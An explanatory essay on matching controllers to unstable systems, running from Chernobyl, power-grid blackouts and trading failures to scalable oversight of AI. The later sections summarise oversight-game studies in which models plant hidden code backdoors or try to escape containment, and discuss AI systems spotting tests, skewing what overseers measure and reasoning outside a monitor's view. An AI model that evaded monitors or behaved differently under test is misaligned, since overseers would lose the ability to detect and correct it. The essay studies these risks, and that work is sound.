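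Most designers also use heat to make the reactor regulate itself. Hot fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting. In most power reactors, water slows the neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium. If the power rises and some of the water boils away, fewer neutrons slow down and the reaction weakens. Deviations in power then shrink partly by themselves, as in a self-regulating steam engine.

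### How Chernobyl lost its margin

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 used graphite instead of water to slow its neutrons. Its cooling water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer, so the reactivity rose. Engineers call this a *positive void coefficient*. More power made more steam, which produced still more power. At high power the hot fuel more than offset this effect, but at low power it did not.

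That night the operators were preparing a test of the electricity supply to the cooling pumps. The power had fallen much further than they intended, and xenon, a reaction product that absorbs neutrons, had built up in the core. To raise the power, they pulled out most of the 211 control rods, but they reached only about 200 megawatts of heat, and the test plan called for at least 700. Investigators later calculated that the rods still in the core were equivalent to about 8 fully inserted ones, fewer than the minimum of 15 that the rules required.

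Withdrawing the rods used up most of the available control. A partly inserted rod absorbs more neutrons as soon as it moves further in, but a fully withdrawn rod has to travel before it has much effect, and these rods took about 18 seconds to go all the way in. Meanwhile, the pumps slowed down during the test, so less water flowed through the core and more of it boiled. Because of the reactor's void coefficient, this boiling increased the amount of control required.

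When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods at first raised the reactivity at the bottom of the core. They had graphite sections below their absorbing parts, and as the rods came down, the graphite pushed out water that had been absorbing neutrons. The margin was also nearer 0.5% than 0.65%, because the fuel had built up plutonium, which produces fewer delayed neutrons than uranium. Power rose far beyond what the reactor could withstand, and explosions destroyed it within about ten seconds.

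The control rods would have been fast enough for a reactor whose power took a minute to grow 2.7-fold, but they were far too slow for one that took a second or less. The operators had moved the reactor towards the faster growth without changing the rods' speed. Better predictions might have persuaded them to stop the test earlier, but could not have made the rods move faster once the surge had begun.

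Soviet engineers then changed both the controller and the reactor. They strengthened the controller by redesigning the rods, shortening the insertion time to about 12 seconds, and adding a separate set of emergency rods that enter the core in about 2.5 seconds. They also installed permanent absorbers and used more highly enriched fuel, which greatly reduced the void coefficient and therefore the amount of control the reactor needed.

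### What the engineers matched

In all three histories, engineers matched the controller to the machine's instability rather than its power. A governor must act before the engine's swings grow, an amplifier's feedback must return before it is half a cycle late, and a reactor's rods must move before the power rises out of control. This contradicts the claim that a controller must become more powerful whenever the system it controls does.

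More powerful machines are often less stable, because the changes that increase performance may remove whatever was keeping deviations small. Low-friction bearings had this effect on steam engines. Anyone applying this precedent from machines to AI therefore has to ask what currently keeps an AI system's errors from growing, and whether making the system more capable would remove it. For instance, people who review an AI agent's work may rely on the agent being slow, even if no one planned that as a safeguard.

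Engineers also had a long time to learn. In the eighty years between Watt's governor and Maxwell's paper, tens of thousands of engines ran, and sometimes failed, individually. Engineers could also abandon designs that nobody managed to stabilise, so the machines that became common were partly the ones people could control. Engineers have had less freedom with power grids, which have to keep running while their owners rebuild them.

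The most important difference is that none of these machines modelled or resisted its controller. Maxwell explained how to find F for a governor by disconnecting the brake, running the machine at two levels of driving power and comparing the speeds. Nyquist's test likewise depends on measurements of the amplifier. Both methods assume that the machine will behave in use as it did in the test, but an AI system may be able to recognise a test and behave differently.

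An AI system might also influence what its overseers measure. The corresponding fault in Black's amplifier would be a change in the resistors. If β fell from 0.01 to 0.005, the gain would double to about 200, and the feedback would hold it at that wrong value almost as precisely as it had held the original gain of about 100.

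## Power grids, markets and software that outgrew their controls

A steam engine needs only one governor, but a power grid has thousands of generators that affect one another. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950, so if every pair could cause a different problem, engineers would have to add controls much faster than they add parts. Grids, financial markets and computer programs have all grown much larger, and investigations of their failures show how well their controls kept up.

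### Planning for one failure at a time

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes a computer model of the grid in eastern North America. The model has more than 40,000 connection points, or about 800 million possible pairs, but only about 55,000 lines and transformers, so most pairs have little effect on each other. However, when a line fails, its power shifts immediately to other available paths and may overload distant lines.

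Operators must keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single important part, and after a loss they have 30 minutes to readjust it so that it could survive another. Just before the trouble began in 2003, the grid could withstand any one of more than 800 such losses. Checking every pair of 800 losses would mean 319,600 cases, and every group of three about 85 million. Operators who readjust after each loss need to check only about 800 cases each time, so their work grows in proportion to the number of parts. But this works only if they notice each loss and have time to respond.

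### The blackouts of 1965 and 2003

On 9 November 1965, some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The Federal Power Commission (1965) traced the failure to a relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects trouble, at a hydroelectric plant near Niagara Falls. In 1963 engineers had set this relay to act at 375 megawatts. The line could carry considerably more, but it usually carried much less, and a low setting helped the relay detect distant faults. Demand then grew until the average flow reached 356 megawatts. The system's operators didn't know about the setting. At 5:16 p.m., an ordinary fluctuation took the flow to 375 megawatts, and the relay disconnected the line.

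When the relay disconnected the line, the power moved to four parallel lines, whose relays disconnected them within three seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area surged into New York State. Four seconds after the first relay acted, the network had broken into separate pieces.

The piece that included New York City was about 1,100 megawatts short. Its power stations had about 1,650 in reserve, enough to cover the shortfall, but most of this was in steam plants, which take minutes to raise their output and couldn't do so in time. One large generator in the city had 350 megawatts to spare but added only 110 before the system collapsed. The operator on duty could have cut off part of the city to save the rest, but had no standing instructions on when to do so and didn't decide in time.

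President Lyndon Johnson wanted the industry to make such failures "not only improbable but impossible" (American Presidency Project). In June 1967 a blackout hit the mid-Atlantic states, and the commission's chairman had to explain it to the Senate the next day (U.S. Senate, 1967).

The blackout of 14 August 2003 was larger than the one in 1965. At 14:14 the alarm software stopped working at FirstEnergy, which ran much of the grid in northern Ohio. No other alarm existed to report the failure, and nobody in the control room noticed it for over an hour. The computers paged the company's technical staff, who restarted a server but didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines disconnected after touching trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, the higher load a line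 can bear for a limited time. Neighbouring companies phoned about the problems, but the operators relied on out-of-date information and discounted the warnings.

The operators could still have contained the failure by cutting off enough customers around Cleveland and Akron, but during the hour they had to act, they didn't know they needed to. The last chance passed at 16:05:57, when a fourth major line disconnected. Many relays then responded to heavy loads as if they were short circuits and disconnected healthy lines, which spread the blackout faster. By 16:13, seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units had shut down and about 50 million people had no electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that a cascade "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started", so the operators could have done little in those seven minutes even if they had known what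 was happening.

The investigators compared the 2003 blackout with disturbances going back to 1965 and found many of the same causes, including trees, poor training, operators who couldn't see the whole system and a lack of automatic safety nets. They also found that the industry had no effective way to track whether anyone carried out the recommendations from past investigations. Utilities had built almost no major transmission lines for 10 to 15 years and had found ways to send more power through the old ones. They had used some of the improvement in grid management to carry more power instead of increasing the safety margin.

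The report also describes a successful intervention. On 2 July 1996, a line in Idaho sagged into a tree, and 2 million people across the West lost power. When similar conditions returned the next day, an operator contained the disturbance by cutting off some customers near Boise as the voltage began to fall.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high. Lightly loaded lines push the voltage up. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth along the lines without doing useful work.

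ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several provinces |
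| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and overvoltage protection disconnected more generators. Operators had to switch the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Automatic equipment cut off customers, as it would to correct a shortage of power, but that couldn't stop a collapse caused by overvoltage. Cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage, because it takes load off the lines.

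Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had damped swings in the flow of power, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. Ellen has this kind of effect in mind when he argues that more control creates more to control. It doesn't support his conclusion, though, because equipment that automatically adjusts reactive power could have dealt with the higher voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the technology for the recommended solutions as ready to deploy.

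According to The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable energy. Many wind and solar plants contributed to the blackout because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations also gave less voltage support than the rules required. Small solar installations made the grid harder to observe, and the panel had to estimate how many had disconnected.

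### Less inertia, less time

Renewable energy also makes it more urgent to control how the grid responds when a power station fails. The heavy rotors of conventional generators turn in step with the grid. If a station fails, the remaining rotors slow slightly and give up some of their kinetic energy, which keeps the lights on while other stations raise their output. Solar panels have no rotor, and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics that don't provide this inertia unless designers add the function.

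On a European grid, which runs at 50 cycles per second, the frequency at first falls each second by about

50 × (share of generation lost) / (2 × H)

H is the number of seconds for which the rotors' stored energy could supply the grid's full output. If H is 5 and a 50-hertz grid loses 5% of its generation, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz each second. It reaches 49 hertz, where automatic equipment starts cutting off customers, in about four seconds, or about two if H is 2.5.

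Halving the inertia halves the time available to respond, even if the grid carries no more power. Four seconds was already too short for people to act, so the change matters mostly for automatic controls. Batteries can respond in well under a second, so they can supply some of the speed that other new technologies make necessary. In Spain the decisive problem was voltage, and ENTSO-E's briefing doesn't list low inertia among the main causes.

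### Markets that can stop

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that a trader had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

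High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts among themselves. If this raises the volume from 40,000 to 80,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 7,200 a minute instead of 3,600, although nobody new wants to buy. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators, reports that these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

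At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard on the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Such a safeguard, often called a circuit breaker, pauses trading when prices fall too far. It makes no predictions, and a pause is acceptable whatever caused the fall. A false alarm causes only a short delay, so the exchange can use the breaker without being sure that anything is wrong. The pause breaks the loop in which each sale triggers the next and gives buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap, though it doesn't itself correct the price. Because trading stops, a controller that reacts more slowly than the market can still cope with it.

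Circuit breakers can also make things worse if traders change their behaviour because of them. China introduced one for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended it within a week. The breaker had closed the market early on two days, and many people thought traders were rushing to sell before it could lock them in. A power grid can't be paused the way a market can, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

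Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lacked a limit of this kind on its own trading. On 1 August 2012, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. A faulty update had left old code running that couldn't detect when an order was complete. The SEC, a US market regulator, found that a system at the firm had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it worked.

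Knight lost more than $460 million. According to SEC figures quoted by Courthouse News, its unwanted positions included about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. If the positions grew steadily, a combined limit of $100 million would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds, with a proportional loss of about $7 million. Enforcing that limit requires only comparing two numbers, and it would have protected the firm better than a forecast. Knight already had automated controls on its overall financial exposure, but Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* reports that the account receiving these trades was not linked to them.

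### What it costs to prove software correct

Knight's staff discovered the fault only when it lost the firm money, but programmers can try to prove before release that a program does what it should. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system, which keeps running programs apart from one another). *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts seL4 at about 8,700 lines of C and its proof at about 200,000 lines, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code. The original proof took about 20 person-years, or one working day for every two lines of code.

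Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years and thinks it could repeat the work in under 10. The group says that conventional high-security certification gives less assurance. By an industry rule of thumb, that certification costs about $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million for seL4. For most software, neither proof nor certification was worth the money. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that bugs usually cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs.

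AI has reduced the cost considerably:

- Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. An earlier attempt with GPT-4 had managed 27% of a different selection.
- He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, reached up to 77.6% on another set of seL4 theorems. When experts worked with the system, it cut their effort in writing proofs by about 80% on average.
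- *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a researcher who used AI assistants to produce a 39,000-line proof about a programming language in less than a month. The seL4 team averaged about 10,000 lines per person-year, so this was nearly 50 times as fast, although lines in different proof languages aren't strictly comparable.

Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also suggests that length is becoming less of an obstacle. But lower prices don't stop proofs from growing faster than the statements they prove. In a 2015 study of seL4 and other projects, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found that the length of a proof grows roughly as the square of the size of its statement, counting the definitions the statement relies on. At that rate, if the price falls by 80%, the same budget covers statements only about 2.2 times as large. If it falls fiftyfold,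 the budget covers statements about 7 times as large.

Designers can avoid much of this growth by keeping the part that needs a proof small. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that a small kernel limits the damage from faults in other programs by isolating them from one another. A computer can then run millions of lines of unverified code on top of a few thousand verified ones. People still have to write the specification, which the system built by He and colleagues needs before it can start. Isolation also doesn't prevent a program from doing harm with permissions it legitimately has, so even a perfect kernel would have let Knight's router send all 4 million orders.

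### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody expects, and the systems are *tightly coupled*, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack. Universities and power grids are both complicated, but university staff usually have time to correct a mistake in one department before it affects others, while grid operators may have little time to stop a fault from spreading.

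Perrow thought that unexpected interactions and tight coupling make contradictory demands on a controller. People on the spot need freedom to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time for that, so it needs central control and drilled responses. He also argued that safety devices add new interactions, as the relays did in the 1965 and 2003 blackouts. He concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

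Researchers at Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to do what Perrow considered impossible. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets within seconds of one another on a crowded deck. The researchers found that crews followed a strict hierarchy in routine work, but that in a crisis authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem, and even junior sailors could stop a landing. The crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and treated small errors as warnings. An organisation can therefore be centralised at one moment and decentralised the next, which answers part of Perrow's argument.

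But a good record may include a lot of luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found many near-accidents behind the apparently excellent safety record of American nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off an alarm meant to protect bases from sabotage. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them from taking off by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

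In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem, rejecting the choice between inevitable accidents and reliable organisations. Accidents happen when nobody enforces the limits that keep a system safe, and this can happen even if every part works. The Niagara relay, for example, operated exactly as set, but the arrangement for reviewing its setting as the load grew had failed. Her controllers include managers and regulators as well as devices, and each needs an accurate model of what it controls. FirstEnergy's operators had a model of the grid that was an hour out of date.

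The cases here fit Leveson's account better than Perrow's. In each, investigators found a missing control that people already knew how to supply, such as an exposure limit, trimmed trees or automatic voltage control. Perrow could reply that there will always be another gap, and the long list of repeated causes gives him some support. But a list of accidents can't show that any particular accident rate is unavoidable, and rates can fall a long way. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the risk of death per flight boarded fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Air traffic multiplied over the same period, so control in aviation has more than kept up with growth.

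### The tasks that automation leaves to people

Many of these controls are automatic, which changes what people have to do. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest tasks, often in the worst conditions, after hours or years with little practice.

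Grid operators get little practice at cutting off a city to save a region. The operators in 2003 had the authority and the duty to do it, but the Task Force notes that the occasion rarely arises. Better automation makes it rarer still. If a system needs rescuing once in ten years, an operator will do it about three times in a thirty-year career.

Airlines deal with this by making pilots practise emergencies in simulators. That works for failures someone has anticipated, but much less well for new ones. For very fast failures, it is often better to let a machine take the emergency action too, as exchanges do with circuit breakers. People then decide in advance when it should act, which is easier than deciding within seconds.

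### Learning from failures that people survive

People usually improved these controls after something went wrong. The 1965 blackout led to a national reliability council, and after the 2003 blackout Congress made the reliability rules mandatory. The 2010 crash led to trading pauses for individual shares. Learning this way is reasonable when failures are limited and people can apply the lessons next time, but it is little help with a technology whose first serious failure might be too large to recover from.

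The historical record is also selective. Airlines no longer fly passengers in hydrogen airships, so a survey of today's transport will miss that failure of control. Accident reports, by contrast, overrepresent failures, because investigators don't write them about days when operators trimmed the trees and the power stayed on.

Even a perfect record is weaker evidence about rare disasters than people tend to think. If a technology has run for 60 years without a catastrophe, and the risk was the same each year, we can rule out only an annual risk above about 5%, with 95% confidence. The record is even weaker evidence about a disaster that would have killed everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on a record that included one. Small failures may not help much in estimating the risk of large ones either. The Task Force found that very large blackouts in North America happen more often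 than a normal distribution, or bell curve, would predict.

Each recovery also depended on something the failure hadn't reached. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and the Spanish operators had help from France and Morocco, whose grids were still running. Knight survived the week because other firms invested $400 million in it. If every grid in Europe had collapsed at once, engineers would have had to restart them without a working neighbour.

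## How oversight of AI changes as models grow stronger

Researchers can measure how well oversight of AI works before an accident, whereas investigators usually found out how weak the controls on a power grid or a trading firm were only after one. Researchers have a weaker model oversee a stronger one whose task is to defeat it, repeat this with many pairs of models, and count how often the overseer succeeds. So far they have done this mainly in games, with models much weaker than today's. The results are still the closest thing to a measurement of the exponent *a* for AI, which determines how fast a controller has to grow.

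### A rating for each role

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied the same system to overseers. If O is the overseer's rating in a game and M is the rating of the model it oversees, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((M − O)/400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

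Each model played both roles and got a separate rating for each, since a model may be better at one than the other. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Their 14 models ranged from a small Llama model, rated 1,103, to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, rated 1,377.

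They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below a certain level, a player can't play at all, and small gains in ability make no difference. Above that level, skill rises steadily with ability. Eventually it levels off because the player has found the best strategy, as most adults have at noughts and crosses.

Engels and colleagues checked this with a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who brings the total to 16 can always win, since the opponent can then reach only 17 to 20. The same is true of 11, 6 and 1. They asked each model to write a program for the game and let the programs play one another. The models' ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy, though some of the weaker models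 fit the pattern poorly.

An overseer can catch up with the model it oversees if the model's performance levels off first. Freivalds' test for matrix products sets such a limit, because a wrong product has at most an even chance of passing a single round of secret coin tosses, however capable the prover is. If the overseer's performance levels off first, making it more capable no longer helps.

### Mafia, debate, code and a war game

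Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen model's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden opponent among them, by discussion and voting | Rises more steeply | Rises |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters has the right answer | Rises | Stays flat |
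| Backdoor Code | A reviewer decides whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI contained in a role-play about a fictional company | Rises | Stays roughly flat |

In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge couldn't see the text that contained the answer. The debaters' rating stayed flat, which makes sense because better debating helps the true side as well as the false one. The judges improved on three sets of questions but hardly at all on a fourth.

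The flat line in Wargames is harder to interpret because another AI model narrated the story, decided what happened, and judged at the end whether the AI had escaped. Stronger models may have gained nothing because a stronger plan doesn't help, or because the narrator couldn't tell a strong plan from a weak one. Engels and colleagues tried changing the rules so that the overseen model's ability mattered more, but this made little difference.

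Backdoor Code is the only one of the four in which the overseen side gained more from general ability. That side started from a low level, and even the strongest models barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest reviewers. The strongest models did better because they more often produced a working fault; their faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models. The steep line therefore mostly measures programming competence, which has improved greatly since early 2025. The 2025 data can't show whether, once every model has that competence, the line would level off or models would begin to differ in how well they hide faults.

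### The inequality as a comparison of slopes

Suppose each extra point of general ability adds m points to an overseer's rating in a game and n points to the rating of the model it oversees. If the model gains 200 points of general ability, its rating rises by 200n. To keep the same chance of winning, the overseer must gain 200n/m points of general ability.

Engels and colleagues plotted their slopes but didn't print the values, so these numbers are only illustrations. If m is 1 and n is 0.5, the overseer needs 100 points for every 200 that the overseen model gains. It needs 800 if m is 0.25 and n is 1, and none if n is zero.

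If we measure capability by the odds of winning, so that every 400 Elo points multiply it by ten, the ratio n/m is the exponent *a* from the earlier model of required control. The exponent is close to zero in Debate and Wargames, below 1 in Mafia, and well above 1 in Backdoor Code. The claim that an overseer must grow at least as fast as the model it oversees is therefore true only in Backdoor Code.

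An overseer with a favourable slope may still start so far behind that it loses almost every game at first. The reviewers in Backdoor Code started with a comfortable lead despite an unfavourable slope. Engels and colleagues therefore advise designers to look for forms of oversight that give the overseer both a favourable slope and a favourable starting position.

### Oversight in steps

An overseer that is too weak to oversee a much stronger model might still be able to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that model proves trustworthy, it can oversee an even stronger one, and so on up to the strongest. Engels and colleagues call this *nested scalable oversight*. Several AI companies have proposed versions of it because it might allow people to control systems far more capable than themselves.

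Every step has to succeed. Adding steps makes each one easier, because the gap between overseer and model is smaller, but it also adds chances to fail. Suppose that in a game where both slopes are 1, the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability but equal to it in the game. The game then favours overseers, since the first overseer can match an opponent with much greater general ability.

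With a single step, the two are equal and the overseer succeeds half the time. Now add a model halfway between them, 200 points above the first overseer. As an opponent, this model is 200 points weaker than the final one, so the first overseer beats it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 76.0%

The halfway model then oversees the final one, again with a 200-point advantage and a 76.0% chance of success. The probability that both steps succeed is the product of the two chances, or 57.7% before rounding each step.

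| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Two steps are best here, but only slightly better than one, and the game's built-in advantage matters far more. If the game favoured overseers by 1,200 points instead of 400 at equal general ability, one step would succeed 99.0% of the time and two steps 99.4%. If it favoured neither side, one step would succeed 9.1% of the time, two steps 5.8% and three 3.2%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in a neutral game with equal slopes. Splitting the task into more steps can help only when overseers already have an advantage.

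A chain of oversight steps also can't extend the advantage indefinitely when overseers and the models they oversee gain equally from general ability. With the original 400-point advantage, the best plan for a final model 800 points ahead in general ability has four steps, and all four succeed together 33% of the time. If the final model is 2,000 points ahead, the best plan has ten steps and succeeds only 6% of the time, because there are more steps and each is as hard as before. If overseers gain more from general ability than the models they oversee, later steps become easier than earlier ones, and a long chain looks much more likely to succeed.

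The calculation assumes that winning the game makes the overseen model fit to oversee the next. But a reviewer who finds a hidden fault in a program has shown only that its author can't be trusted, and still has to produce a trustworthy one. The steps may also depend on one another. If the first overseer misses a flaw in the second, that flaw could make the second worse at finding the same flaw in the third. The whole chain would then be more likely to fail than the multiplication suggests. Engels and colleagues mention that such dependence could compound errors or reduce them.

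### How often the overseers would succeed

For each of the four games, Engels and colleagues used the measured slopes to calculate the best number of steps and the resulting chance of success. With a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final model, the overseers would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates generally fall as the gap widens.

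The result in Debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so Debate's much higher score is not directly comparable with theirs.

All four rates fall far short of the safety standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators want a nuclear reactor's chance of core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, while the best of these forms of oversight would fail nearly half the time.

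The rates are also uncertain. The strongest of the 14 models was only 274 points ahead of the weakest, so no pair in the experiments had a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues got their figures by extending the fitted lines, although their own theory predicts that the lines will eventually level off. Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like as well as how capable a model is. The overseen models misbehaved because the researchers asked them to, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. Describing an escape in a role-play is also much easier than carrying one out, and real code is larger and more complicated than the short programs in Backdoor Code.

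The overseers in the games also had no special training and no tools such as automated tests. A company that depended on such an overseer would presumably give it more help. The rates are best read as showing how much the outcome depends on the kind of oversight, and that a favourable slope doesn't guarantee a good chance of success.

### The half-life of control

Developers release new models regularly, so they would have to repeat the whole procedure. Suppose they do this once in every period τ, each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still having control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ), and it falls to one half after

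τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

Engels and colleagues call this the *control half-life*. They call p the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. In an apocryphal story, he estimated a less than 3 in 100,000 chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

| Chance of failure each time | Half-life with one attempt a year | Half-life with one attempt a month |
|---|---|---|
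| 48.3%, as in Debate | about 1 year | about 1 month |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 1% | 69 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 years | about 580 years |

Waiting longer between attempts preserves control just as reliably as making each attempt safer. A developer who can't reduce the chance of failure can still double the half-life of control by introducing new models half as often, assuming this doesn't make the steps between them larger.

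The formula also assumes that p is constant. If p starts at 10% and halves with every attempt, the chance of never losing control is about 81%, so the half-life is infinite. If p rises as models become stronger, the half-life is shorter than the formula implies.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In these games the overseer only judges or investigates, but in practice it often also teaches. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that get good ratings. If the model is more capable than its raters, it might learn to copy their mistakes.

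*Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, using a small model in place of the human raters. The small model labelled a set of questions, with many errors, and a larger model was trained on those labels. The larger model often did better than its teacher. A plausible reason is that the larger model already knows how to do the task, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want. In that case, the teacher's scattered errors would be harder to learn than the right answers.

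Burns and colleagues trained a strong model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the teacher, and measured how much of the gap in accuracy the student recovered. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 90% when trained on correct answers, the gap is 30 points. A student that gets 78% when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered 18 of those points, or 60% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model and the training method reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers. On the task closest to actual practice, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10%.

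As in the four games, the effect of a stronger student depended on the task. With the same teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks and less on chess puzzles.

Human errors may also be easier to learn than a small model's, because people share misconceptions. A capable student could learn to predict what a rater will believe instead of what is true. The experiments may also have been too favourable because large models had already read a great deal of human writing about the kinds of tasks tested, and no such writing exists for tasks that no human can do.

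In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) found that students gain more from the method when they and their teachers know different things. They also found that different models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. Overseers in a chain may therefore miss the same mistakes.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) trained a model without a teacher. They searched for labels that were consistent with one another according to the model, and used those labels to train it. On tests of mathematics and truthfulness, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. But the method can bring out only ideas that the model already has. It could not discover an arbitrary preference that the researchers invented, for poems that mention the sun. People who want an AI system to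 respect their particular wishes still have to communicate them.

Engels and colleagues suggest treating training on weak labels as another game, with its own ratings and slopes, but leave this for future work.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Outside experiments, developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute. The monitor reviews the other agent's actions and written reasoning. The two may be almost equally capable, so whether oversight works depends more on what the monitor can see.

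Models solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. A monitor can search this text for signs of a plan to misbehave. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the chain of thought do better than those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, considered the method promising but imperfect, warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

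A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning learns less if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing. AISI measured this ability with mathematics problems. According to ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier could only solve problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

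If the same holds for planning, a monitor loses its usefulness gradually. A plan that takes more thought than the model can manage without writing must still appear at least partly in the text, but a simpler plan may not. As models improve, they can form more plans without writing them down. Mathematics problems are only a rough guide to which plans need writing, since a model might be better or worse at planning without writing than at doing algebra that way.

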